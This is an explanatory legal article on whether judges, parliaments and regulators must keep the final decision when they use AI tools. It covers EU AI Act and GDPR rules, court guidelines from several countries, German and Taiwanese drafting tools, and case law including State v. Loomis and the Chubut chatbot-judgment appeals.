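# AI Decision Support in Courts, Parliaments and Regulators: Legitimacy and the Human Final Decision

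## Who holds the power to decide, and what AI now does for them

AI decision support is the use of an AI system to inform, recommend or draft a decision that a person or body has the legal power to make. Courts use it to search case law, summarise files, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend and draft judgments. Parliaments and regulators use it for tasks such as drafting bills and regulations. In each setting the law assigns the decision to a person or body, and the debate is about how much of the work behind it an AI system can do before that person or body is no longer the one deciding.

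That problem arises when courts use AI for core judicial functions. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), which compares Brazil, China and the United States, distinguishes these uses from court management and contact with the public. A chatbot that answers questions about court fees belongs to the last category and does not decide cases.

### Decision authority

Decision authority is the legal power to make binding decisions. It belongs to an office or a body, and the holder has it even if someone else knows more about the matter. Courts, parliaments and regulators each get it differently.

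Judges get the power to decide by appointment, or in some American states by election, and the law protects that power by making judges independent, so no minister may tell a judge how to decide a case. Constitutions often explicitly reserve the power to judges. Article 109 of the Lithuanian constitution, which Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2025) cites in *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, provides that only judges administer justice. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges (Article 92), makes them independent and subject only to the law (Article 97), and gives every party a right to the lawful judge, meaning the one whom rules fixed in advance assign to the case (Article 101). *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte), begins its account of the legal limits on AI with these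 articles. In the United States, Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) likewise states, before listing possible uses, that judicial authority rests solely with judicial officers and not with AI systems.

Parliaments get their authority from elections. The chamber exercises it as a whole, by voting, so no single member can enact anything. Regulators get their authority from the statute that creates them. The statute sets out who decides, such as a board or a commissioner, and on what matters. A regulator that goes beyond the statute acts without legal authority.

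Quasi-judicial bodies sit outside the courts but, like judges, decide individual cases by applying law to facts. For example, a tribunal may hear an appeal against the refusal of a benefit, or a competition authority may decide whether companies fixed prices and how much to fine them. Members of these bodies may not be judges, and a court can usually review their decisions. But they still hear the parties, establish what happened and give reasons, so most of the questions about AI in courts also apply to them.

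People with the power to decide have rarely worked alone. Civil servants prepare files for ministers, and staff write papers for a regulator's board. Many judges, especially in appeal courts, already work from drafts by their legal assistants, and Strikaitė-Latušinskaja likens AI drafts to these. Having help does not in itself show that somebody else made the decision.

### Bound and discretionary decisions

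The law leaves more choice in some decisions than in others. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. Compensation for a delayed flight in the European Union comes close to this, since the airline owes a sum that depends on the distance if the delay was long enough and no exception applies. In a discretionary decision, the law lets the decision-maker choose between outcomes. A judge sentencing a drunk driver picks a penalty from a range, and two careful judges may pick different penalties without either making a legal error. A parliament voting on a bill has an even wider choice, limited mainly by the constitution.

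Most real decisions combine bound and discretionary elements. Even in a flight compensation claim, somebody has to assess the evidence and interpret vague legal terms to judge whether a storm or a strike counts as an exception. Routine cases can also involve discretion. Drink-driving cases are similar enough to be attractive for automation, but each ends in a sentence that the law does not fix.

### The steps of a decision

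A judicial decision has six steps, and AI help can enter at almost any of them. The table follows a drink-driving case.

| Step | What the judge does | AI help at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Find the facts | Reads the file, hears evidence on who drove and how much they had drunk | Summary of the file, transcript of testimony |
| Find the law | Looks up the offence and earlier rulings | Search |
| Apply the law to the facts | Asks whether the proven facts amount to the offence | Sorting of the case into a known type |
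| Choose the outcome | Acquits or convicts, and sets the sentence | Risk score, proposed outcome |
| Write the reasons | Explains the findings and the sentence | Draft text |
| Sign | Adopts the text as the court's judgment | None: the signature makes the text binding |

When an AI system writes a full draft that includes an outcome, it covers several rows of the table at once. It proposes how the law applies, who wins and why, and the human reads the draft only after it is finished.

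The steps also do not always follow the order a table suggests. A judge who writes out the reasons sometimes finds that they do not support the outcome, and returns to an earlier step. Writing is in that sense part of deciding, so a tool that takes over only the writing may still remove a chance to reconsider.

Regulators and quasi-judicial bodies go through much the same steps when they decide individual cases. Parliaments do not, because they make the law instead of applying it, and they often have no duty to give written reasons.

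### What AI does at each step

Search is the most common kind of help and the easiest to defend. South Korea's court administration has rolled out its own AI platform for legal research and trial management, The Korea Times reported in early 2026. The Michigan Supreme Court has bought an AI research tool. In Germany, courts across Rhineland-Palatinate use an AI research service from the legal publisher juris, and several other states are testing it. With all of these tools, the judge still has to read the results and decide which authorities govern the case.

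However, a court that uses AI to search for information can end up using it to establish facts. In June 2024 the Gelderland District Court in the Netherlands acknowledged that it had asked ChatGPT about the lifespan of solar panels and the price of electricity, and had used the answers in assessing damages. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja treats this as a supportive use, because the court used the chatbot for background information and made the decision itself. She also reports the criticism that such answers are hard for the parties to contest because they have no identifiable sources.

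Some tools summarise or organise the facts of a case. At the end of 2024, Bavaria completed the rollout of Codefy, a program that structures the contents of court files. MAKI, a project led by Lower Saxony, goes further by summarising the files in mass litigation and setting their contents side by side for the judge. Two regional courts, Hildesheim and Osnabrück, were testing it in spring 2026. The judge still decides everything in such a case, but works from material that a program selected.

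A risk score is a prediction that informs the choice of outcome. The best-known example is COMPAS, an American system that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge can disregard the score. Critics have accused COMPAS of racial bias and a lack of transparency, and a defendant who cannot see how the score was calculated has little basis for challenging it.

Systems can also point towards an outcome, before or after the judge has formed a view. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, the branch of government that runs the courts, launched an AI sentencing information system in February 2023 to accompany its new trials with citizen judges. China's "smart courts" act later. According to Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, they issue an "abnormal judgment warning" when a ruling departs from earlier cases. The warning proposes no outcome and the judge can still go ahead, but Strikaitė-Latušinskaja sees it as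 pressure to conform.

### Three drafting tools

Drafting tools come nearest to the decision itself, and the two best-known examples are not in regular use.

Frauke, short for *Frankfurter Urteilskonfigurator elektronisch* (roughly, "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator"), was a project of the Frankfurt local court and IBM for claims by air passengers. The caseload explains the interest. In Cologne, where Lufthansa has its seat, the local court alone had some 37,300 proceedings, according to figures from the German judges' association in a paper before the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. The slides in IBM's *KI basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (2024) set out how the tool worked:

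1. The AI extracts information about the case from the parties' written submissions.
2. It suggests passages of standard text that fit this information and the operative part of the judgment, the lines that state who wins and what they get.
3. It fills the case details into the passages.
4. The user finalises the document with a few changes.

Frauke took the ruling (the operative part of the judgment) as an input and assembled reasons around it. Press and academic accounts often present Frauke as a working system, but the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) list it as a completed project that produced a demonstrator in 2022.

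A related tool, OLGA, is in live operation at the higher regional courts of Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, where it helps with the mass of appeals over manipulated diesel engines. According to a statement to the Landtag NRW, both tools analyse, classify and structure the claims, after which the judge can be offered standard passages or rulings from parallel cases. In a more ambitious pilot at the local court in Erding, near Munich airport, the system extracts data from the passenger's claim and drafts a judgment for selected types of case. The claim gives only the passenger's side, so the judge has to make sure that the judgment also addresses the airline's defence.

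In August 2023, Taiwan's Judicial Yuan announced a generative AI system that would draft rulings in two kinds of criminal case: drink-driving and aiding fraud. Its developers had trained it on rulings from 1996 to 2021. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the judge would enter whether the defendant was guilty, whether they had confessed and which provisions applied before the AI wrote a draft. *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a note by the Taipei law firm Winkler Partners, stresses that the judge would still decide the facts, the law and the sentence, and could adopt, change or disregard the draft.

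On paper, the human handles the first four steps and the machine handles the fifth. Critics still had concerns. In September 2023 the Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups asked the Judicial Yuan to explain to the public, before it used the system, how it would prevent erroneous and biased judgments (Taipei Times, 2023). The Judicial Yuan had planned to extend automatic drafts to other "highly repetitive" matters such as theft, hit-and-run accidents and loan repayments, according to a policy report quoted in ChinaTalk's *Taiwan’s AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5*. Instead it suspended the system, as Liu (2026) records in *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents*.

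Liu proposes sorting documents by how closely they touch the core of judging. Generative AI would not be used for fact-finding, applying the law or forming the judge's conviction, but a machine could produce routine enforcement papers as long as a human confirms them. The German court presidents similarly hold that AI may prepare, structure and standardise but does not replace judicial decisions. They expect the largest early gains from using it for repetitive preparatory work.

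### The robot judge that Estonia is not building

No system described so far issues a judgment by itself. The usual counterexample, from Estonia, is wrong. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked for a "robot judge" to settle small claims of up to €7,000, and books and articles have repeated the story since. In February 2022 the ministry denied that it was developing an AI judge to replace human judges, either for small claims or for court procedure in general. It wanted to automate procedural steps, an aim many court administrations share.

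### How many people in the courts use AI

Anyone with a browser can use a chatbot outside official projects. The most widely quoted figures on such use come from a 2023 survey by UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. UNESCO (2024) reports that 93% of the "judicial operators" surveyed were familiar with AI technologies and 44% already used tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. UNDP, the UN's development agency, reports that 73% of respondents to the same survey wanted mandatory regulation. UNESCO has since written guidelines for courts and tribunals.

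*The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, a conference page of the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that the survey drew just over 500 responses from 96 countries. That averages about five people per country, too few to describe any one judiciary. "Use for work" also covers anything from polishing an email to drafting a judgment. The survey dates from 2023, when chatbots were new, so the share of users is probably higher today. The gap between use and guidance is more informative, because it means that in 2023 many people in the courts were choosing for themselves at which step of a decision to use AI.

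### The question

In nearly all of these systems, a human still signs the decision, but the signature does not show whether that person deliberated for a week or glanced at a finished draft for a minute. The question is therefore whether the people who hold decision authority in courts, parliaments and regulators must make the final decision themselves, whatever an AI system recommends, and what they must do for it to count as theirs. The answer affects whether a decision is legally valid, whether it has a moral claim to bind people, and whether those who live under it will accept it.

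## How keeping the decision differs from overseeing the machine

Rules on AI in public bodies often call for a "human in the loop". The phrase can refer to two separate duties, and a court can fulfil one while breaching the other.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor, correct or stop an AI system, chiefly to prevent error and harm. A court oversees a drafting tool when it trains staff to use the tool, logs its output, checks a sample of drafts each month and gives someone the power to switch it off. Retained decision authority means that the holder of decision authority must make the final decision personally, whatever an AI system recommends. A judge has to meet this requirement in each case, even if the court has tested the tool thoroughly and found no faults.

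| | Human oversight | Retained decision authority |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Catch errors and prevent harm | Fix who speaks for the institution |
| Who may perform it | Any competent person with the power to intervene | Only the office-holder, or the members of the body |
| What satisfies it | A working power to intervene | An actual decision in each case |
| Effect of better AI | Fewer checks may be enough | None, unless the law changes who decides |
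| Result of a breach | A fine or an order to comply | A decision that a higher court may annul |

### Five differences

Oversight exists because machines make mistakes, so its value depends on how many mistakes people find and correct. Keeping the final decision with a human settles who speaks for the institution. If a law professor wrote a better judgment than the judge, it would bind nobody, because the professor holds no judicial office. An AI draft likewise binds nobody until a judge issues it as a judgment.

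Anyone with the right skills can oversee a system, and some of the work suits analysts better than judges. Suppose that a tool drafts 5,000 tenancy rulings a year and often misreads handwritten letters. An analyst who compares drafts from the whole court can spot the pattern, whereas a judge who sees ten of these cases a month probably cannot. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) concludes that when courts make judges responsible for overseeing the systems they use, the task is too big for those judges alone. But only the judge has the power to make the final decision about who wins, even though the analyst may understand the tool far better.

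Oversight requires a working power to intervene but not its constant use, so someone who watches a system for a month without intervening may have done the job perfectly. A judge, by contrast, has not decided a case if they could have rejected the AI's draft but never considered whether to. Judges who consider each case themselves fulfil the duty to decide, even if they agree with the AI every time. This makes retained decision authority harder to verify than oversight, because an inspector can test a stop button but cannot observe a judge's thinking.

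Better AI weakens the case for some forms of oversight. If a tool made fewer mistakes than the people checking it, some of their corrections would do harm, and a court could reasonably check less. But a low error rate would not give the tool a judge's authority, because the law determines who holds that authority. Better AI may also weaken the political case for leaving a decision with a human, and a legislature can change the law, at least where the constitution does not reserve the decision for a judge. Until the law changes, the tool's accuracy does not entitle the human to hand the decision over.

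Breaches of the two duties also have different consequences. Poor oversight is a compliance failure, and a regulator may fine the organisation or order it to change its practice. The individual decisions can still stand if they are otherwise sound. If nobody with decision authority made the decision, the decision itself can be challenged, and the party who won may lose the ruling. Courts in several countries have dealt with such challenges since 2025.

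### An article for oversight, a recital for the decision

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, deals with oversight in a binding article and with the judge's final decision only in its preamble.

Article 14 applies to the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who carry out the oversight must be able to:

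- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people need the authority to intervene in how the system works, but not necessarily the legal power to decide the case.

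Article 14 does not require these people to decide anything. A special rule on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, comes closest. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But even this rule requires only verification, which any two people with the right skills can do.

Providers and deployers who breach their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a court may face no fine. The Act does not invalidate a judgment if the court oversaw its software badly.

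Under *Recital 61*, one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles, AI tools can support the decision-making power of judges "but should not replace it", and final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

Recitals set out the reasons for an EU law. They can influence how courts interpret it but are not binding, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes in discussing a later reform. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one, and in 1998 that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the articles that follow it.

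Recital 61 is therefore not binding on its own, despite the word "must". A tenant who lost her home through an AI-drafted judgment that no judge had read could not get it annulled based on the recital alone. She could cite the recital only to support her reading of a binding rule. The phrase "human-driven" is also vague. It arguably covers a process in which a clerk starts the system and looks over the result, although no judge has decided anything. The recital's reference to the decision-making power of judges supports a stricter reading, in which the human has to be the judge.

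The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lean towards the stricter reading. They treat the sentence as reaffirming the essential role of judges and link it to two binding provisions. Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union requires effective legal protection, and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. If people in the EU have an enforceable right to a decision by a human judge, it probably comes from these provisions and from national constitutions such as Germany's. The AI Act adds little to it. Other EU law or national law can also forbid a court from using a tool that complies with the Act.

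### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers AI systems intended to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, and in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. The Commission reads this as covering systems that help with either task.

Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft guidelines, a human check at the end does not keep a product out of the class. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The Act does exempt some listed systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare an assessment or improve work that a human has already completed. The way people work with a system can help to show that its task is this limited. But a provider cannot obtain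 the exemption merely by requiring human involvement, and systems that profile people are never exempt.

The reasoning is sound. The Act classifies a system as high-risk because of the harm it could do, and the duty to oversee the system follows from that classification. If adding a human took the system out of the high-risk class, the rules meant to make that human's work effective would no longer apply.

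Most judgment-drafting tools fall within the class. The Commission's examples include a system that analyses a case and drafts the reasoning or the ruling, and one that drafts decisions in small claims from structured data and templates. Another example is a tool for repetitive cases that extracts facts from the claims, searches for similar decisions and suggests passages for the judgment. This tool closely resembles the German tools Frauke and OLGA. The Commission would assess it as a whole, even though a tool that only extracted facts might be exempt.

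Search tools generally stay outside the class, unless they select precedents by analysing the facts of the case. Transcription is also outside, but that could change if an AI system also summarised the transcript or picked out the key arguments. The classification roughly follows the steps of a judicial decision, and systems that help interpret the facts, apply the law or choose the outcome face stricter treatment.

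Whether the human or the machine works first also affects whether a program can qualify for an exemption. A program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points the judge seems to have missed can qualify, because the judge has already done the work. If the program writes the first draft, it cannot qualify, even when a particular judge rewrites every line.

The class is narrower in terms of who uses the system. The Act does not define "judicial authority", and the Commission reads the term as covering courts, some special tribunals and other bodies that exercise judicial functions. Paragraph 411 excludes data protection authorities and competition authorities that act as administrative bodies. Many of the quasi-judicial bodies in this debate are therefore outside point 8(a), even if their work closely resembles a judge's. For example, if such a competition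 authority uses AI to draft a decision fining a company for price-fixing, the system is not high-risk under this point, but a similar system may be high-risk when it helps the court that hears the company's appeal.

The authority's board must still decide despite this exclusion, because its duty comes from the statute that created the authority and from administrative law, which apply however the AI Act classifies the software. Parliaments are in a similar position. The other part of point 8 concerns systems intended to influence elections and referendums, so neither part covers a tool that drafts bills, but the chamber must still vote.

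Point 8(a) covers some people outside the court. A court-appointed expert who uses AI to prepare a report on the court's instructions may be acting on the court's behalf. The parties' lawyers are not, so point 8(a) does not cover the software they use to write their submissions.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have come out by early December. Like the draft, the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but expects national supervisory authorities to follow the guidelines.

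The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date. Systems on the market before that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. However, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court that buys a drafting tool in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it. Where national law already requires the judge to decide personally, that duty applies from the first day the court uses the tool.

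### The right not to face a purely automated decision

Data protection law starts from the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* explains that such decisions are generally unlawful unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

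People who face an automated decision under the contract or consent exception can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. If a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could pay someone to click "approve" on every result. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities closed it, at least on paper, by requiring meaningful rather than token involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

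The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, the agency outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that only the banks made decisions.

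The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank would then have to explain the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, while the agency that did know would have no such duty.

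After SCHUFA, having a human at the end of the process no longer settles whether a decision is automated, because the influence of the machine's output also counts. By the same reasoning, a risk score that judges routinely follow could itself be the decision, whoever signs the judgment. It is far from certain that the reasoning extends this far, because the case concerned a private company and consumer credit, and criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule. Data protection authorities also have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant would have to raise the point before a court.

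Article 22 requires less than retained decision authority. Any employee with the competence and power to change the result can provide the human involvement, so the rule does not reserve the decision for a particular office. It protects individuals but not companies, although companies have an equal interest in having a judge decide their case. It also allows people to consent to an automated decision, whereas a litigant's consent does not normally allow a judge to leave the judgment to someone else, because the judge owes a duty to the public as well as the parties.

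An amendment to Article 22 is under discussion but not in force as of early December 2026. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One aim is to make the contract exception easier to use, so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary even if a human could have made it.

The proposal has changed several times since. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), included the point about contracts in a recital. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed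 their negotiating position in October, and that talks on the final text can begin once the Parliament has settled its own. On 17 November, Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

The outcome matters a great deal to banks and insurers, but less to courts and regulators, because their decisions do not rest on a contract with the people concerned. The relevant exception for courts and regulators is authorisation by law.

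### How judicial bodies word the rule

Bodies that write rules for judges tend to address the final decision more directly than the AI Act does. Their rules differ in wording and in what a judge must do to comply.

China's Supreme People's Court has one of the firmest rules reserving decisions for humans. In its December 2022 opinions on judicial AI, it ruled out replacing judges with AI in deciding cases, however far the technology develops. AI results may serve only as a reference, and the judge is responsible for the judgment. Users may also decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. However, the opinions also allow courts to use AI results to supervise trials, so judges can be free to ignore a recommendation even where smart courts issue "abnormal judgment warnings".

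The Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, published guidelines in 2024 that bar judges from delegating their decision-making authority to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, however capable. The Council thus extends to AI the old rule that a judge may accept help from a clerk but may not let the clerk decide. The Federal Court of Canada made a procedural commitment in December 2023 not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public, which leaves open what it might do after a consultation.

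Brazil's rule is more detailed than the Canadian and Chinese texts, which focus on who decides and give less guidance on how a judge should treat an AI draft. Resolution 615, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, allows judges to use generative AI as an aid. It forbids them to use it to decide cases autonomously, without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review, and the judge remains fully responsible for the decision. A judge who starts from an AI draft and checks it carefully therefore complies with the rule.

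UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals are the most general of these texts because they have to suit many legal systems. They accept AI as an aid to judicial work but not as a substitute for human judgment and legal reasoning. They are not binding, unlike Brazil's resolution, which binds most of the country's courts.

The Canadian and Chinese rules apply however capable AI becomes, so improvements in the technology do not weaken the judge's authority to decide. The texts from all four countries and organisations are vague about how closely a judge has to examine a draft before the decision counts as the judge's own.

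### One tenancy case, three arrangements

An invented case shows how much this can matter. A tenant's rent is €800 a month. When her heating breaks down, she reports it to the landlord in a handwritten letter and then withholds three months' rent, or €2,400. The landlord sues to evict her. In this invented country, a landlord can evict a tenant whose arrears exceed two months' rent, here €1,600. But a tenant owes less rent while a serious defect she has reported goes unrepaired, and the court assesses how much less.

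That assessment is discretionary, and it decides the case. If the court reduces the rent by a third or more, the arrears come to €1,600 at most and the tenant stays. If it reduces the rent by 20%, she owes €1,920 and has to leave. The court's AI system missed the letter, so its draft judgment orders eviction with no reduction.

**A registrar who can halt the system.** The court lets the system issue judgments while a registrar, an official who manages cases but has no power to decide this one, watches over it. The registrar is trained, sees every outgoing ruling and can hold back a single case or stop the whole system. This can satisfy human oversight even though the error in the tenant's case may still get through, since no form of oversight catches everything. Retained decision authority is missing, even if the draft is correct, because nobody with the power to decide the dispute has decided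 it. The judgment would probably also be a solely automated decision under Article 22, and so unlawful unless a law authorised it. Parliament could give registrars the power to decide small tenancy claims, but the registrar would then have to decide each case instead of watching for faults.

The system now sends a 1,200-word draft judgment to a judge, who approves it after 40 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 170 words in that time, so the judge cannot have read the whole draft, let alone the case file.

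The judge has the power to override the draft, so the arrangement offers human oversight on paper. It is doubtful that this oversight is effective, especially if the court expects its judges to handle 90 drafts an hour. Retained decision authority is met only in form, because the authorised judge signed the draft without deciding how far the broken heating reduced the rent, or even knowing that the issue arose.

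Whether the judgment survives an appeal depends on what the higher court examines. Under a process test, the court checks whether the judge deliberated, and a log showing 40 seconds would be strong evidence that the judge did not. Under a reasons test, it checks whether the stated reasons are adequate. This judgment would probably fail that test because of the missing letter, but a well-reasoned draft could pass even if no judge had read it. Forty seconds could be enough if the tenant had admitted the arrears and raised no defence, because the law would then fix the outcome and a judge could check a one-page order in under a minute.

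**A judge who forms a view before reading the draft.** The judge spends 25 minutes on the file and finds the letter. The judge thinks a home without heating in winter justifies halving the rent, which leaves arrears of €1,200, so the tenant can stay. The judge then opens the draft, sees that it orders eviction, works out that the system missed the letter and rewrites the ruling. The judge has retained decision authority, and would also have retained it if the draft had contained a good argument and the judge had changed their mind after weighing it.

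The judge has caught an error, but the court still needs human oversight of the system. Someone has to report that the system has a problem with handwritten letters, find out whether it affected earlier cases and get the provider to fix it. The system also remains high-risk under the AI Act however carefully this judge uses it, because its purpose is to draft judgments.

Working in this order is slow because the AI saves time only on the writing, so a busy court will be tempted to give the judge an AI summary instead of the file. If the summary leaves out the same letter, the judge can still form a view before reading the draft and decide the case personally. But the court will have failed to oversee the machine, and the tenant will lose her home because of a mistake that nobody noticed.

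## When a judge or arbitrator has handed the decision to AI

A higher court that suspects a judge of leaving a decision to AI can apply a process test, which examines how the judge reached the decision, or a reasons test, which examines only the written judgment. The process test directly addresses the judge's duty to decide, but it requires evidence about something that happens in private.

Courts in Argentina, Canada, Colombia and the United States have faced versions of this problem, and they disagree about which test to apply.

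### A risk score that may not determine the sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court distinguished early on between getting help from a program and delegating the decision to it, in State v. Loomis (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The state corrections department's sentencing report included high-risk scores for him from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

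Loomis argued that the court's use of his COMPAS scores at sentencing violated his right to due process. He said he could not challenge their accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept secret how it weighted the factors. He also objected that COMPAS drew on data about groups, although he was entitled to an individualized sentence.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. They may consider a score alongside other factors, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains the scores must also warn the judge about their weaknesses, including that the scoring method is secret and that studies suggest such tools may wrongly rate minority offenders as high-risk more often.

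The rule that a score must not determine the sentence is about how the judge decides, but the court enforced it by looking at the judge's stated reasons. The trial judge had named other factors and later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. This is fairly weak evidence that the score was not decisive, because a high score can lead a judge to give the other factors more weight without noticing. But Loomis's judge had worked out the reasons personally, so the court did not have to decide what independent reasons are worth when an AI system produces both the reasons and the score.

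### A conviction with a chatbot's message in it

That problem arose in Chubut, a province in Argentine Patagonia. On 4 June 2025 a criminal judge in the town of Esquel, sitting alone, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for a robbery. According to the judge, in November 2023 the man had broken a window of a flat, climbed in and taken 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars.

The case depended heavily on security camera footage. A police officer recognised the defendant and his car in it. A forensic expert found the images too poor for a full comparison, but concluded that the man in them looked very much like the defendant. Three defence witnesses said the defendant was at work in another town at the time.

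The defence asked the judge to exclude both the footage and the expert's report. It had seen no formal record of how the police copied the footage, and the report was dated five days after the expert was due to examine the images. The judge rejected both objections in section IV of the judgment. The line above that section contained a message from a chatbot: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

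The defendant appealed over the evidence and the sentence, and did not mention AI. The judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, the local criminal appeal chamber, noticed the message when they reached section IV. On 15 October 2025, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the chamber annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

Earlier that year, Chubut's highest court had issued rules that allow judges to use generative AI but require them to review the output, remove personal data and never delegate a decision to the system. In separate opinions, all three members of the chamber thought that the trial judge had probably broken at least some of these rules, since section IV contained the names of people in the case. None of them found it proved that the judge had delegated the decision.

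Carina Estefanía was the most suspicious. She argued that a judge who had properly supervised the tool would have noticed its message before signing. Since the judge had not disclosed how he used AI, neither the parties nor the chamber could trace his reasoning. She saw a threat to the right to the "natural judge", the counterpart of Germany's right to the lawful judge. She also found it odd that the judge wrote in section IV that he had accepted the evidence for an assessment he "developed" on the following pages, as if he had weighed it before deciding whether it was admissible.

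Martín Zacchino thought the message alone was not enough, because the rules permit AI. He went through its wording. "Re-edited" could mean that the chatbot had only polished the judge's text. "Without citations" meant that readers could not check the sources, and "copy and paste" left unclear how much of the section was the judge's own. Zacchino could not tell whether the chatbot had tidied up the judge's solution or devised it, and he concluded that the judgment lacked proper reasons.

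Hernán Dal Verme also accepted that either explanation was possible. He checked the record of the oral verdict for reasons that might save the judgment, but found only a statement that the evidence was valid. He therefore treated section IV as an unsupported assertion. He also asked whether the chatbot had information about the defendant's earlier convictions, which could have biased its answer.

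The chamber did not answer the defence's objections itself, because a convicted person in Argentina has the right to have a higher court review the conviction. If the chamber had supplied the missing reasons, nobody would have reviewed them.

### The reversal

The prosecutors took the case to the province's highest court. On 13 March 2026 the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, reversed the chamber's ruling. It argued as follows:

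1. The province's code of criminal procedure allows a court to annul a judgment only if an irregularity has affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm.
2. Appeal courts review the reasons that a judge states. The deliberation behind them is secret, and judges who had to account for every source and tool would lose some of their independence.
3. The AI rules bind judges, and ignoring them is a breach of duty. But the rules do not create a new ground for annulling judgments.
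4. A court's inability to reconstruct how a judge wrote a judgment does not prove that AI replaced the judge's own thinking or that the defence suffered.

The court sent the case back to the chamber without confirming the conviction. Different members of the chamber were to decide the defence's original complaints, and the court made its view of AI binding on them. Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* (2026) notes that both courts agreed that judging cannot be delegated. They disagreed about what an appeal court may do when it cannot tell whether a judge has done so.

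### Which Chubut court had the better argument

Formally, the chamber annulled the conviction because its reasons were inadequate. But the chamber's main complaint was that nobody knew who had produced those reasons, which is a complaint about process. If an unknown origin were enough to make reasons inadequate, very few judgments would be safe, because an appeal court can almost never verify how a judge reached a conclusion. Estefanía held that judges must disclose their use of AI, a duty she derived from general principles of transparency and supervision. The guidelines she quotes do not state it.

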